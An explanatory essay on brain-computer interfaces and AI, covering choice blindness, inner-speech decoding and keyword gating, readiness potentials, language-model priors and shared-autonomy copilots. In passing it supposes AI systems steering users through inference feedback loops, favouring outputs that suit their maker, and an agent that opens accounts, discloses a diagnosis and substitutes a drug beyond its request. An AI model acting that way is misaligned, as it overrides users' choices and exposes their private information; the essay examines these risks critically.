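### Why asking the user may not help

One remedy is to show users what the system has inferred and ask whether it is right. This works well for sentences but may work less well for preferences and moods, because people do not always notice when someone attributes the wrong choice to them.

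In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 cases, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

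Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said later that they had suspected something, the researchers put the total at no more than 26%. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Participants with unlimited time to choose did somewhat better but still missed most of the swaps.

Most of them then explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so the original intention had not always disappeared. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

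Choice blindness extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers chose between two jams or two teas and then unknowingly received a second sample of the one they had rejected. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite choice blindness as a reason why BCI users might overlook manipulation or explain it away. For example, a system might draft three replies to a message, estimate from the user's reactions which one they prefer, and select it. If the estimate is wrong, the user may still find the selected reply reasonable and give a reason for having wanted it. A company that asked "Was this what you wanted?" would record a success, but the user's answer would not show whether the system worked well or favoured whichever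 reply suited its maker.

This goes beyond the evidence in some respects. Neither experiment involved a BCI, and participants had little at stake in choosing a face or a jam. Someone who has spent a minute trying to tell their daughter something probably has a firmer idea of what they meant, and would object to the wrong words. Choice blindness is more likely to matter for quick, minor choices, though an assistant may make hundreds of those in a week. Encouragingly, Johansson and colleagues found that participants who caught one swap became suspicious and watched more closely, so they also analysed the data without the trials that followed a first detection. Users who know that a system sometimes gets their preferences wrong may check it better than users who have heard only that it understands them.

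Inferences about moods and mental states are even harder for users to check. If a headset reports that its wearer was stressed at three o'clock, the wearer can compare the report only with their memory, which the report itself may influence. People can reliably say which sentence they were trying to speak, but they are much less reliable about how attentive they were during a meeting, and they cannot say which stage of sleep they were in at four in the morning. Disclosing such an inference is valuable because it lets the user know that it exists, but they may need an independent measurement to find out whether it is correct.

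### What decoding can reveal now

The risk depends on what a decoder can extract from a recording, which currently varies a great deal with the equipment and the question.

| Inference | Evidence so far | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The words someone is trying to say | Implants produce accurate sentences in daily use | Surgery, and calibration with that person; some imagined words may come through as well |
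| Whether someone approves of an event they are watching | Zander and colleagues steered a cursor with it | Hundreds of calibration trials, and knowledge of what was on the screen |
| Whether an image means something to someone | Martinovic and colleagues did better than guessing, but were often wrong | Repeated images and a wearer who keeps fairly still |
| The gist of a story someone is hearing | fMRI decoders give a paraphrase at best | A scanner, hours of recordings and the person's cooperation |
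| Stress or focus | Consumer EEG headsets give rough estimates | Little movement or electrical interference |
| Any thought or memory, on demand | No system can do this | |

Zander's cursor and the headset attack both worked by sorting a person's reactions to known events into a few categories. Such a system can infer very little about a person who sits alone thinking about their childhood. It can infer more about someone who spends the day looking at a screen that another party controls, because that party can keep choosing new things to test. Companies can also run stored recordings through later models, so the limits of today's decoders protect only people whose recordings no longer exist.

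Bodily data other than brain signals, such as variation in heart rate, can also support inferences about mental state or health, with varying accuracy (World Economic Forum, 2025). Bhattacharjee and colleagues agree that low-resolution EEG may reveal little more than kinds of personal data that the law already regulates. A smartwatch company could therefore draw undisclosed inferences too. For a person with a speech implant, the main difference may be the lack of alternatives rather than the data, since they can't stop using the device, even for an afternoon, without losing their voice.

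A hidden inference can do harm even when it is inaccurate. For example, if an insurer ran a depression classifier on recordings from 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, and it classified 80% of each group correctly, it would flag 80 people who are depressed and 180 who are not. That means 69% of the people flagged would not be depressed. They could challenge the result, perhaps with a doctor's letter, but only if they knew about it. A better decoder would wrongly flag fewer people, but those who never heard of the result would still have no way to object.

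The same concern arises in criminal justice. According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), António Guterres advised governments in August 2026 to prohibit the compulsory use of several kinds of brain technology, including applications that "claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories". The word "claim" matters because a court could do as much damage by believing a worthless decoder as by misusing a good one. The report also warned that state authorities might obtain neural data from consumer devices or introduce it as evidence. People who buy a headset to help them relax are unlikely to expect its readings to be used against them in court.

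The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026) sets out the view of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. It describes systems that can potentially infer mental states a person has not expressed, then adapt to those states, personalise their influence on the person and shape the person's thinking through continuous feedback. The group's recommendations include legal protection for both neural data and the inferences drawn from it, according to era.gv.at's summary, *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026).

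Users would find this kind of feedback loop especially hard to check while they are part of it. Suppose an assistant infers that its user is frustrated, when the user is only tired, and starts offering shorter, simpler replies. The user accepts them because they take less effort. The system treats each acceptance as confirmation and offers fewer long replies. After a few months, the user writes in a plainer style, and neither their satisfaction nor the acceptance rate would indicate that the original inference was wrong. Discovering the error would require a record of what the system inferred and when, and a comparison with a period in which it did not adapt.

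No one has shown a BCI doing this to its users. The European group says that many of the capabilities it discusses remain unevenly developed, and that regulation should be proportionate both to what systems can do now and to what they might plausibly do later. Elizalde, a legal researcher quoted by the Open University of Catalonia, UOC (2026), similarly says that neurotechnology combined with AI "could potentially" make inferences about the content of a person's mind and affect their mental processes. Researchers have inferred reactions from EEG and adapted a cursor to them, but there is much less evidence that a system could use such inferences to change what people want.

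## When a brain signal counts as a command

Even when a system decodes words from the brain correctly, it needs grounds for treating them as an instruction. Suppose a man with a speech implant is annoyed with his sister and thinks, "I'm not going to her wedding," then calms down a minute later. If the implant had sent her that sentence, it could have harmed him even with every word right, because he never meant to say it.

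### Thought, preparation, attempt and command

The man's sentence begins as a passing thought, words he forms in his mind without trying to express them. If he is going to speak, his brain prepares the movement, and some of that activity may come before he is aware of having decided. Then he attempts to speak, whether or not his muscles respond. The attempt is an endorsed command if he directs it at the system, knows roughly what the system will do, and stands by the attempt.

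van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, call a user's control over whether the system speaks, and what it says, "executory control". A system that acts on a thought or a preparation takes that control away, but real cases do not always fall neatly on one side of the line.

When a system is controlled by inner speech, it is hard to exclude thoughts that the user does not mean as commands. Silently rehearsing a message to hear how it sounds may produce much the same brain activity as silently dictating it, so the system needs an agreed signal, such as a password, to tell the two apart.

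Preparatory brain activity is hard to rule out as a command when the user wanted the result. Nancy Smith, a trial participant, played an on-screen keyboard by imagining she was playing it. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, her system detected the intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted to play, and the piano seemed to her to be playing itself. She wanted those notes, but if she had changed her mind in those few hundred milliseconds, the note would have sounded anyway.

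An attempt to speak can be deliberate but not meant for the system. For example, a woman might tell her carer "Yes, delete it" about a television recording while a software agent is waiting for her to answer whether it should delete some photographs.

A user can also endorse words after a language model has written them. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user who has only a vague idea of what to say, reads the model's version and thinks, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" The user saw the words and could have refused them, so sending them respects the user's choice, even if it is less clear whose words they are.

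In these cases, whether a signal counts as a command depends largely on whether the user could have withheld it and whether they directed it at the system. The people who unknowingly steered a cursor with their reactions gave it no commands, however reliably it went where they wanted. An involuntary reaction may be good evidence of what someone would like, but it is not a request for the system to act.

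### What a decoder can pick up from inner speech

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied whether a decoder can tell a thought from an attempt to speak. Their four participants had electrode arrays in the motor cortex. Three had ALS and one had had a stroke. Three could still make sounds, though strangers could not understand them, and one could move only his eyes.

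The researchers began with seven short words, which the participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard and read silently. From one woman's brain signals, a classifier identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say and 72.6% of those she imagined saying, compared with the 14.3% expected from random guessing. For another woman, it identified 92.1% of the words she heard and 80.0% of those she tried to say. In the brain areas that responded most strongly, each word produced a similar pattern whether the person tried to say it, imagined saying it or heard it. The imagined pattern differed mainly in being weaker.

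Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences at their own pace while a decoder turned them into text. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26% and 54%. Each test used only 15 to 29 sentences. All three participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because imagining took less effort.

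These participants were imagining sentences on request. But a decoder that Kunz and colleagues trained only on attempted speech still decoded imagined sentences better than chance. A system built to decode attempted speech could therefore pick up thoughts by accident.

To test whether this extends to thoughts nobody asked for, the researchers gave two participants a grid of coloured shapes and told them to count one kind, without mentioning counting in words. The decoder could output only numbers, and it decoded each one separately, so it could not fill in a rising sequence. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial, as they would if the participant were counting silently. They did not rise when the researchers ran the same analysis on imagined sentences.

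Another participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Before she moved it, the researchers could decode the directions from a speech area of her brain. They could not when she memorised only one arrow, or a drawing made of three lines. The signal was stronger when they told her to remember the arrows in words than when they told her to picture them, which suggests they were decoding silent rehearsal and not a plan to move her hand.

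The decoder recovered very little of this private speech. With the full vocabulary, it produced an average of 0.45 numbers per counting trial for one participant and 2 for the other, although each trial had 10 to 20 shapes to count. When the researchers asked people to think of things like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. They didn't publish it, partly for privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it reflected what the participants were thinking. Nobody decoded a complete, intelligible sentence from free thought. The man in the opening example would probably be safe with this decoder, but mainly because it works badly on thoughts like his, and better electrodes could change that.

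### Training a decoder to stay silent

Kunz and colleagues found one useful difference between attempted and imagined speech: trying to speak shifts the overall level of brain activity in a consistent direction, whatever the word. They call this direction the "motor-intent" dimension. It was present even in the man who could move only his eyes, so it does not depend on moving the mouth.

To find it, they averaged the recordings of attempted words to get a centre, c_a, did the same for imagined words to get c_i, and took the direction from one to the other:

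v = (c_a − c_i) / ‖c_a − c_i‖

Suppose, as an invented example, that two electrodes average 30 and 20 spikes a second during attempted speech, and 22 and 14 during imagined speech. The difference is (8, 6), which has length 10, so the unit vector v is (0.8, 0.6). Typical attempted speech scores 0.8 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 36, and typical imagined speech scores 0.8 × 22 + 0.6 × 14 = 26. A cut-off of 31 would separate them.

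If drift raised the first electrode's rate by 8, a typical thought would score 0.8 × 30 + 0.6 × 14 = 32.4 and pass for an attempt. Kunz and colleagues guarded against the same problem in their experiment by mixing attempted and imagined words at random within each block of trials. Otherwise, a change in the recording over time could have looked like a difference in intent.

Instead of setting an explicit cut-off, they trained a neural network on both attempted and imagined speech, labelling attempted sentences with their sounds and imagined sentences as silence. The network learned to output almost nothing for imagined speech and still decoded attempted speech as well as before. However, they tested it only on stored recordings.

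Hearing other people speak can also falsely activate a BCI, as Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't put words in my mouth*. If that happened during a conversation, the system might attribute a visitor's words to the user. Training seems to help with this too. *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex* describes two people with paralysed vocal tracts whose speech detector was trained on recordings of them reading and listening. It produced no false activations during long periods of listening, reading or mental imagery.

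*Distributed cortico-subcortical networks enable robust speech state detection from sparse intracranial recordings* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that automatically detecting speech from brain signals could protect users, as well as save them effort, by limiting decoding to moments when they mean to communicate. The researchers recorded four epilepsy patients reading sentences aloud and trained a network to label each tenth of a second as speech or rest. Its accuracy exceeded 90% in the best case but fell when they simulated continuous use.

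Even 90% accuracy would be too low for a gate that relied on single readings. At ten readings a second, the gate would make about one mistake every second, so a practical detector would have to combine many readings and respond more slowly. The patients were also speaking aloud, and "rest" meant the silence before they began. The experiment did not test whether the network could tell an attempt to speak from silent rehearsal, which is the harder distinction and the one privacy depends on.

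### A password in the mind

Someone who wants to communicate by inner speech can't use a decoder that produces no output during inner speech. They need gating, a mechanism that keeps decoding off until the user deliberately turns it on. Kunz and colleagues built one that uses a mental keyword. They chose "chittychittybangbang" because it has a distinctive sequence of sounds and people rarely think it by chance. The software suppressed all output unless it detected the keyword at the start of a sentence.

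One participant tested the gate in real time with 40 sentences, imagining each once with the keyword and once without. The gate opened or stayed shut correctly in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%). With so few trials, the researchers estimated a plausible range of 93.23% to 99.97%.

That is a good result for a first test, but a recognition rate is weak evidence of how often the gate would open by mistake in daily life. Half the test sentences began with the keyword, and the researchers set the language model to treat its presence and absence as equally likely. At home, the user would have thousands of thoughts without the keyword.

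Suppose a user has 5,000 stretches of inner speech a day that are not meant for the system. If the gate wrongly opens for one in 10,000 of them, it will open by mistake once every two days on average. If it wrongly opens for 1.25% of them, matching the overall error rate in the test, it will open by mistake about 62 times a day.

The experiment cannot show which of these is closer to the truth. It included only 40 sentences without the keyword, and even if the detector made no errors on those, its false-opening rate could still be as high as 7%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 stretches of inner speech with no false openings. This imaginary user would take six days of ordinary thinking, with the detector running, to produce that many.

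Missed keywords matter less than false openings. If the user opens the gate 50 times a day and the system recognises 98% of the attempts, it will miss about one a day, and the user can think the keyword again. Designers can therefore make the detector stricter, which causes more misses but fewer false openings.

They can also ask for confirmation. If a false opening is followed by a false "yes" one time in 100, the system will act wrongly once in 200 days instead of once in two. This assumes the two errors are independent. If a conversation about the film *Chitty Chitty Bang Bang* opens the gate, someone in the same conversation may well say "yes". For users who can manage it, confirmation by eye movement is less likely to fail for the same reason as the keyword.

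How long the gate stays open also matters. If it stays open until the user closes it, it could expose hours of thoughts, instead of the single thought it would expose if it closed after each sentence.

### How late a person can change their mind

People often start to do something and then stop. A 2016 experiment by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, described in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna et al., 2016), measured how late they can stop. It used the readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG over motor areas that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement.

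Ten people played a game against a computer. They won a point by pressing a button on the floor while a light was green, and lost one if they pressed it after the light had turned red. At first the light turned red at random times, and the players won about two-thirds of the rounds. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise the readiness potential and had the computer turn the light red when it detected one, and the players' wins fell to about a third of the rounds.

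In about 20% of these later rounds, the light turned red and the player pressed the button anyway. In about 15%, the player began to move but stopped before pressing the button. In many others, the light turned red but the player did not visibly move, either because the computer had raised a false alarm or because the player had cancelled the movement very early.

To find out which, the researchers included rounds in which the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the player's muscles activated. When the light did turn red that early, players almost never moved. At least some of the rounds without visible movement also showed a different sign of movement preparation. The researchers concluded that people could cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, up to a "point of no return" about 200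 milliseconds before the muscles activated.

If a system detects the readiness potential 600 milliseconds before a movement and acts at once, the user loses the 400 milliseconds in which they could still have decided against moving. Blankertz and colleagues add that the point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next and may be impossible to identify in any single case. They conclude that a system should not trigger critical actions from preparatory brain activity.

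The 200-millisecond figure includes the time needed to see the light and respond, so it may not apply to someone who decides on their own not to act. *Probing for Intentions* cites another experiment, in which Matsuhashi and Hallett put the limit at about 130 milliseconds. Both figures are measured back from the start of a movement, so neither can be measured in a fully paralysed user.

The players also had little reason to press the button at one moment rather than another. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* discusses experiments suggesting that the readiness potential may be absent before more deliberate choices. The veto result is therefore good evidence about cursors and robotic arms, but it does not show how late someone can withdraw a decision to send an email.

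### Whether preparation may start an action

Bhattacharjee and colleagues would let a system become more sensitive when it detects that a user is preparing to reach for something, so that it responds faster and more accurately once the conscious attempt arrives. The system would not be allowed to start the reach on the preparatory signal alone. They would also have it regularly check what it infers from preparatory activity against what the user then does, and give more weight to conscious signals if the two differ.

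An invented example shows what the rule adds to ordinary accuracy. In any half-second, the odds that a woman will reach for her cup are 1 to 99. A preparatory signal is 20 times as likely before a reach as at other times, and a signal of an attempt is 50 times as likely. If the system detects both signals and treats them as independent, it can multiply the odds by 20 and then by 50.

| Evidence | Odds of a reach | Probability |
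|---|---|---|
| Preparation only | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Attempt only | 50 to 99 | 34% |
| Both | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

If the robotic arm moves only when the probability passes 90%, it needs both signals, as the rule requires. But if a better sensor made the preparatory signal 1,000 times as likely before a reach as at other times, preparation alone would give 91%, and a system that considered only probabilities would start the arm. The rule forbids this, because the 91% is a forecast of what she will do, and she may not have decided yet.

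Two further findings support the rule. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, researchers showed people the size of their readiness potential after each movement and asked them to make it as small as possible. They found no evidence that anyone could do this and still move voluntarily. If users can't suppress the signal, they can't use it to tell a system to wait. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* reports that a similar preparatory signal comes before imagined sounds, so the signal does not show that someone is about to speak aloud.

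One objection to the rule is that it delays action. Blankertz and colleagues describe a study in which 18 people in a driving simulator followed 20 metres behind another car at 100 km/h. A detector that combined brain, muscle and pedal signals could recognise emergency braking about 130 milliseconds early, which would shorten the stopping distance by 3.66 metres and could prevent a collision. But the driver might realise at the last moment that it would be better to steer around the obstacle. The car could instead use the early signal to tighten the seat belts, which does no harm if the driver changes their mind.

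The same compromise suits many BCIs. A robotic hand could begin to shape its grip, or a computer could load a program, without committing the user to anything. For speech at 75 words a minute, a delay of 130 milliseconds adds less than 2% to the eight seconds it takes to say ten words. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that requiring a separate signal to begin speaking can be a greater drawback, because it interrupts the flow of conversation.

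Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rule is a sound default for actions with lasting consequences, but it seems too strict for some others. A wrong note on a piano does no damage, and a player might reasonably prefer an instrument that responds early, as long as she makes that choice in advance and can reverse it. The rule also needs a minimum standard for what counts as an attempt. If preparation lowers the threshold far enough, the system will mistake ordinary noise for an attempt and in effect act on preparation alone.

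### What a user authorises by delegating

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a 2025 demonstration by Synchron in which a paralysed man controlled his smart home through a brain implant without giving a separate command for each step. They expect future systems to carry out whole tasks after "high-level mental approval".

Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues compare choosing a goal in this way to using an autopilot, since the user has no further say in how the system reaches it. They call the ability to adjust an action under way "guidance control." A user may have full control over whether an agent starts a task but almost none over how the agent carries it out.

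Suppose a system cleanly decodes the request "Order more of my usual painkillers" from a user's brain signals, the request passes every check, and the user confirms it. The usual pharmacy has run out, so the agent opens an account with another one, enters the user's diagnosis on a form, accepts a different brand and pays extra for delivery. The request clearly covered visiting a pharmacy's website and paying the normal price, but not disclosing a diagnosis to a new company or changing the medicine, even though both steps served the goal.

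People face the same problem when they instruct a human assistant, and the usual answer makes sense here too. A request authorises the ordinary means of carrying it out, and the assistant should check before doing anything the person would expect to be asked about. Someone using a BCI may keep requests short because each word takes effort. This leaves more for the agent to fill in, but the agent should not treat the brevity as permission to skip those checks.

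Errors also build up over a long task, and the user's approval of the original sentence doesn't catch them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* that a language model's hallucinations can cause significant errors when an agent chains actions together. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of matching what the user wanted, and the errors are independent, the whole task will go as intended about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

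Asking for approval at every step would catch more mistakes but defeat the purpose of delegating. Chen and colleagues consider the objection that users would have to check constantly for errors through an interface that lets them say little in reply. They answer that an agent can show how confident it is and ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. That helps when the agent is uncertain, but it does not ensure consent, because an agent may be quite sure that a new pharmacy needs the diagnosis when the user has not agreed to share it.

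It is better for the agent to ask before any step that spends an unexpected amount, reveals private information, speaks to others in the user's name or cannot be undone. In the pharmacy example, the agent could ask one question covering the new company, the diagnosis, the substitute and the delivery charge. The user would make two decisions in all, the second about facts that nobody knew at the time of the first.

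The user's answer has to be deliberate. An agent with access to brain signals might detect a favourable reaction to the substitute medicine, but it should not treat that reaction as approval, even to save the user the trouble of replying. The user may only be relieved to find any painkiller in stock, which is not the same as agreeing to take a different drug.

Some systems act continuously and can't stop to ask for consent before each action. Chen and colleagues describe NeuroChat, an AI tutor that estimates a learner's engagement from EEG and adjusts the difficulty of the material. The learner never commands an adjustment, so any consent has to be given beforehand and cover a limited kind of action. For example, a learner who agrees to easier explanations when their attention drops has not agreed to let the tutor report their attention to a teacher.

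The gate also has to be more reliable when the user delegates to an agent. If a false opening puts a stray sentence on the screen every other day, the user can delete it, but an agent that receives the sentence directly may send a message or buy something before the user notices. A wake phrase like the "Hey Neuralink" in the Grok demonstration therefore has to let through far fewer false requests than one that only starts a text editor.

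Users also need to be able to withdraw their consent while the agent is working. A stop command should not require a long mental keyword, and the system should accept it on weaker evidence than a start command, because a false stop delays the user by a few seconds and makes them repeat the request, while a missed stop lets the agent carry on against their wishes. When an action is dangerous to interrupt, such as holding a hot drink near someone's face with a robotic arm, the system must stop by moving the device to a safe position instead of just cutting the power.

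## Whose words and movements they are

A user can give a deliberate command and still say something they didn't mean. Suppose a woman with a speech implant tries to say "I want to go alone," and the screen shows "I want to go home." The sentence is fluent and plausible, so her visitor gets up to fetch her coat. Her brain signals favoured "alone", but the language model gave "home" a higher probability, which outweighed the signals.

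### When the language prior outweighs the brain signal

A decoder with a language prior chooses the output y that maximises p(x | y) × p(y). The first term, the neural likelihood, is the probability of recording the signal x if the user was trying to say y. The second is the prior, the probability of y before the system takes the recording into account. By Bayes' rule, the product is proportional to the probability that the user meant y, given the signal. If "alone" and "home" are the only candidates, the calculation might look like this:

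| Word | Neural likelihood | Prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alone | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 14% |
| home | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 86% |

The signal favours "alone" by 3 to 2, but the prior favours "home" by 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 6 to 1 for "home". For "alone" to appear, the signal would have to favour it by more than 9 to 1.

The system is working correctly. Suppose the woman reaches this point in the sentence 100 times, meaning "home" 90 times and "alone" 10 times. Each time, the signal has a 60% chance of favouring the right word, always by 3 to 2. A decoder that used only the signal would get about 60 sentences right, including six of the ten with "alone". With the prior, the decoder outputs "home" every time, which raises accuracy to 90% but leaves her unable to say "alone". All ten errors fall on the less predictable sentence, which her visitor most needs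 to hear correctly.

Engineers can adjust the balance by raising the prior to a power w, so that the system maximises p(x | y) × p(y)ʷ. At w = 0 it ignores the prior. In this example, "alone" wins whenever w is below about 0.18. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) compared different weights on magnetic recordings of brain activity from 13 trained musicians, using two poems. Decoding worked best at an intermediate weight, and imagined speech needed more weight on the language model than heard speech. More weight always helped when the researchers supplied the correct preceding words, but when the model built on its own output, its mistakes carried forward. Once "home" is on the screen, the model predicts the next words to fit it.

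The paper suggests that future speech BCIs could rely more on linguistic context whenever the neural signal is uncertain. That would probably get more words right on average, but it would also give the language model the most influence when the user's signal is least able to override it.

*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) points out that a prior can improve communication while the neural input remains necessary. If the woman's signal favoured "alone" by 30 to 1, the odds would still favour it by more than 3 to 1 after including the prior, so a better recording could restore her word.

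It is unclear how often priors change the meaning of what people try to say in daily life. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) concludes that priors improve fluency and error rates in constrained settings, but that researchers have yet to establish the real-world risks. On one benchmark, built from a single participant's recordings, a system combining a pretrained neural model with an audio language model cut the word error rate from 25% for the previous system of its type to about 10%. But word error rate doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning, since it counts "home" in place of "alone" as one wrong word, the same as "a" in place of "the".

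Language models can also fill in much more than a word. In *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026) imagine a system that detects a pattern associated with frustration. Depending on the context, a language model might turn the pattern into a request for help, a wish to change tasks or a complaint of physical discomfort. They use the term "agency erosion in translation" for the gradual loss of the user's meaning as the decoder reduces a rich mental state to a simple category and the language model then builds a polished sentence from that category. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this happens.

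They suggest training such a model on the user's own writing to preserve their phrasing and humour. The output would probably sound more like the user, but old messages are evidence of what someone used to say. If the woman had never before asked to go anywhere alone, a model trained on her writing could make the word even harder to say.

### Blending the user's movement with the AI's

In shared autonomy, a common method is to add the two commands together, as *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes. A simple version of the rule is:

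u = (1 − a) × user command + a × AI command

Here u is the command the device receives, and a is the AI's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose a man steers a robotic hand left towards a cup of tea at 4 centimetres a second, while the AI infers that he wants a cup of water on the right and steers right at the same speed. With a = 0.25, the hand moves left at 2 centimetres a second. With a = 0.5, it stays still. With a = 0.75, it moves right at 2 centimetres a second, although he is still steering left. A good AI would take his persistence as evidence that it had chosen the wrong cup, but if it didn't, he could not overrule it.

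When the user and the AI both steer towards the tea at 4 centimetres a second, the hand moves at that speed whatever the value of a. A successful reach would look the same whether the user controlled all of the movement or almost none of it.

### The UCLA copilots

The best-known test of shared autonomy in a BCI is *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, which Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. Three of the four participants had no impairment, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. All wore EEG caps. The paralysed man moved a cursor left by trying to move his left leg, right by trying to move his right leg, up by trying to move both, and down by keeping still. The others moved their hands and feet.

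In the first task, participants moved the cursor to one of eight targets arranged in a ring and held it there for half a second. The AI copilot received the cursor's position and the decoded velocity, but not the EEG itself. It used these to estimate how likely each target was to be the correct one, and pulled the cursor towards the likelier targets. The researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. It practised on simulated brain commands, gaining reward when the cursor moved towards the correct target and losing reward when the cursor moved away.

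The copilot raised the paralysed participant's hit rate 3.9-fold and the other participants' performance 2.1-fold, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, an earlier version of the paper by Lee, Lee and colleagues, puts his improvement at 4.3-fold. It reports that with the copilot, the median time between first touching a target and settling on it fell from 4.74 to 0.05 seconds. The time taken to first reach the target did not fall significantly.

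In the second task, participants steered a robotic arm above a table while a different copilot located coloured blocks and crosses with a camera. The copilot picked up a block whenever the gripper came within 2.54 centimetres of one, and put it down when the gripper came that close to a cross. Without the copilot, participants had to hold the gripper near a block for four seconds to trigger a grasp. In single-block trials, the paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. He also used it to move four blocks in sequence in about six and a half minutes, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

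The participants' brain signals determined where the cursor went. Nobody told the copilot which target was correct, so it had to infer this from the decoded movements. If it had picked a target at random, it would have been right one time in eight, but the median success rate was 100%. The timings suggest that the user did much of the work of moving the cursor to the target, and that the copilot did most of the work of steadying it there, though the copilot influenced the cursor throughout.

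Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, says that the AI reduces the user's mental load without taking control away. That fairly describes choosing among eight targets, but the experiment did not test other kinds of control. The copilot's set of possible targets was fixed in advance, and the researchers chose which one the user had to reach. Someone who wanted to leave the cursor in empty space between two targets would have had to work against the copilot's pull. Lee and colleagues say that the system would fall back on ordinary BCI control for a task without set goals, such as drawing, but it would first need to recognise that the user was drawing.

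Hit rates also don't measure whether participants felt that they were moving the cursor. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that shared autonomy may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. The sample was small and included one paralysed participant, whose results may not carry over to others. A copilot can help only if it has a usable signal of what the person wants. The team tried the system for a day with two more people with paraplegia but could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue.

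### Authorship, agency and intent fidelity

Intent fidelity is how closely the output matches what the user meant, regardless of how fluent or successful it looks. Authorship is how much the user's own choices determined the words or movement. Agency is the user's power to start, steer and stop the action, and the sense of agency is the feeling of having that power. These qualities often occur together, but an AI can improve one while weakening another.

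| Case | Intent fidelity | Authorship | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A synthetic voice says "home" instead of "alone" before the user can stop it | Low | The language model supplied the word that mattered | Low |
| An AI drafts three replies, and the user picks one that says exactly what she thinks | High | Shared | High, if she can reject all three |
| A robotic arm fetches the right cup by its own route, and the user cannot interrupt it | High | The user chose the cup and the AI chose the movement | Low once the arm starts |
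| A user spells out "now", but noise turns it into "not", which she can delete | Low until she corrects it | Nobody else chose the wrong letter | High |

Fidelity includes tone as well as words. If a man bitterly tells his daughter "I'm fine" and the synthetic voice says it cheerfully, she may misunderstand him even though the transcript is perfect. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that most speech BCIs aim for correct, intelligible words, which often leaves the voice flat, and that word error rate does not measure whether tone is preserved.

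Scientific American describes a Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak but already communicates at conversational speed with help from Grok, which suggests and drafts replies. Nita Farahany, an ethicist and one of Bhattacharjee's co-authors, suspects that a chatbot that mediates everything a person says would have an outsized influence on them. "What you express, you incorporate into your identity," she says. If she is right, a user who picks drafts close to what they meant could gradually come to think what the drafts say.

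There is more evidence about how assistance with movement feels. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes an experiment in which a little computer assistance supported people's sense of agency, while a lot reduced it, even when the assistance helped them reach their goals.

Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) report in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* that earlier research on assistive robots found a similar trade-off, but their own results are less clear. Thirty healthy adults, working in pairs, used EEG, eye tracking and jaw clenches to control robots in a simulated kitchen. At the most manual level, they steered the robot with their gaze and chose its actions through EEG. At the middle level, they picked a location and the robot drove itself there. Under full automation, they only chose a food and a drink. Ratings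 of positive agency differed across the three levels overall, but only just, and no two levels differed significantly.

The feeling of control can also mislead. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (2026) reports that this feeling depends heavily on the timing and predictability of the system's actions, and on how well they fit the user's own. A smooth, well-timed AI's movements might therefore feel like the user's own even when the AI contributes most of the movement. Nancy Smith had the opposite experience when an on-screen piano played the notes she wanted but seemed to her to be playing itself.

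### When better scores hide a loss

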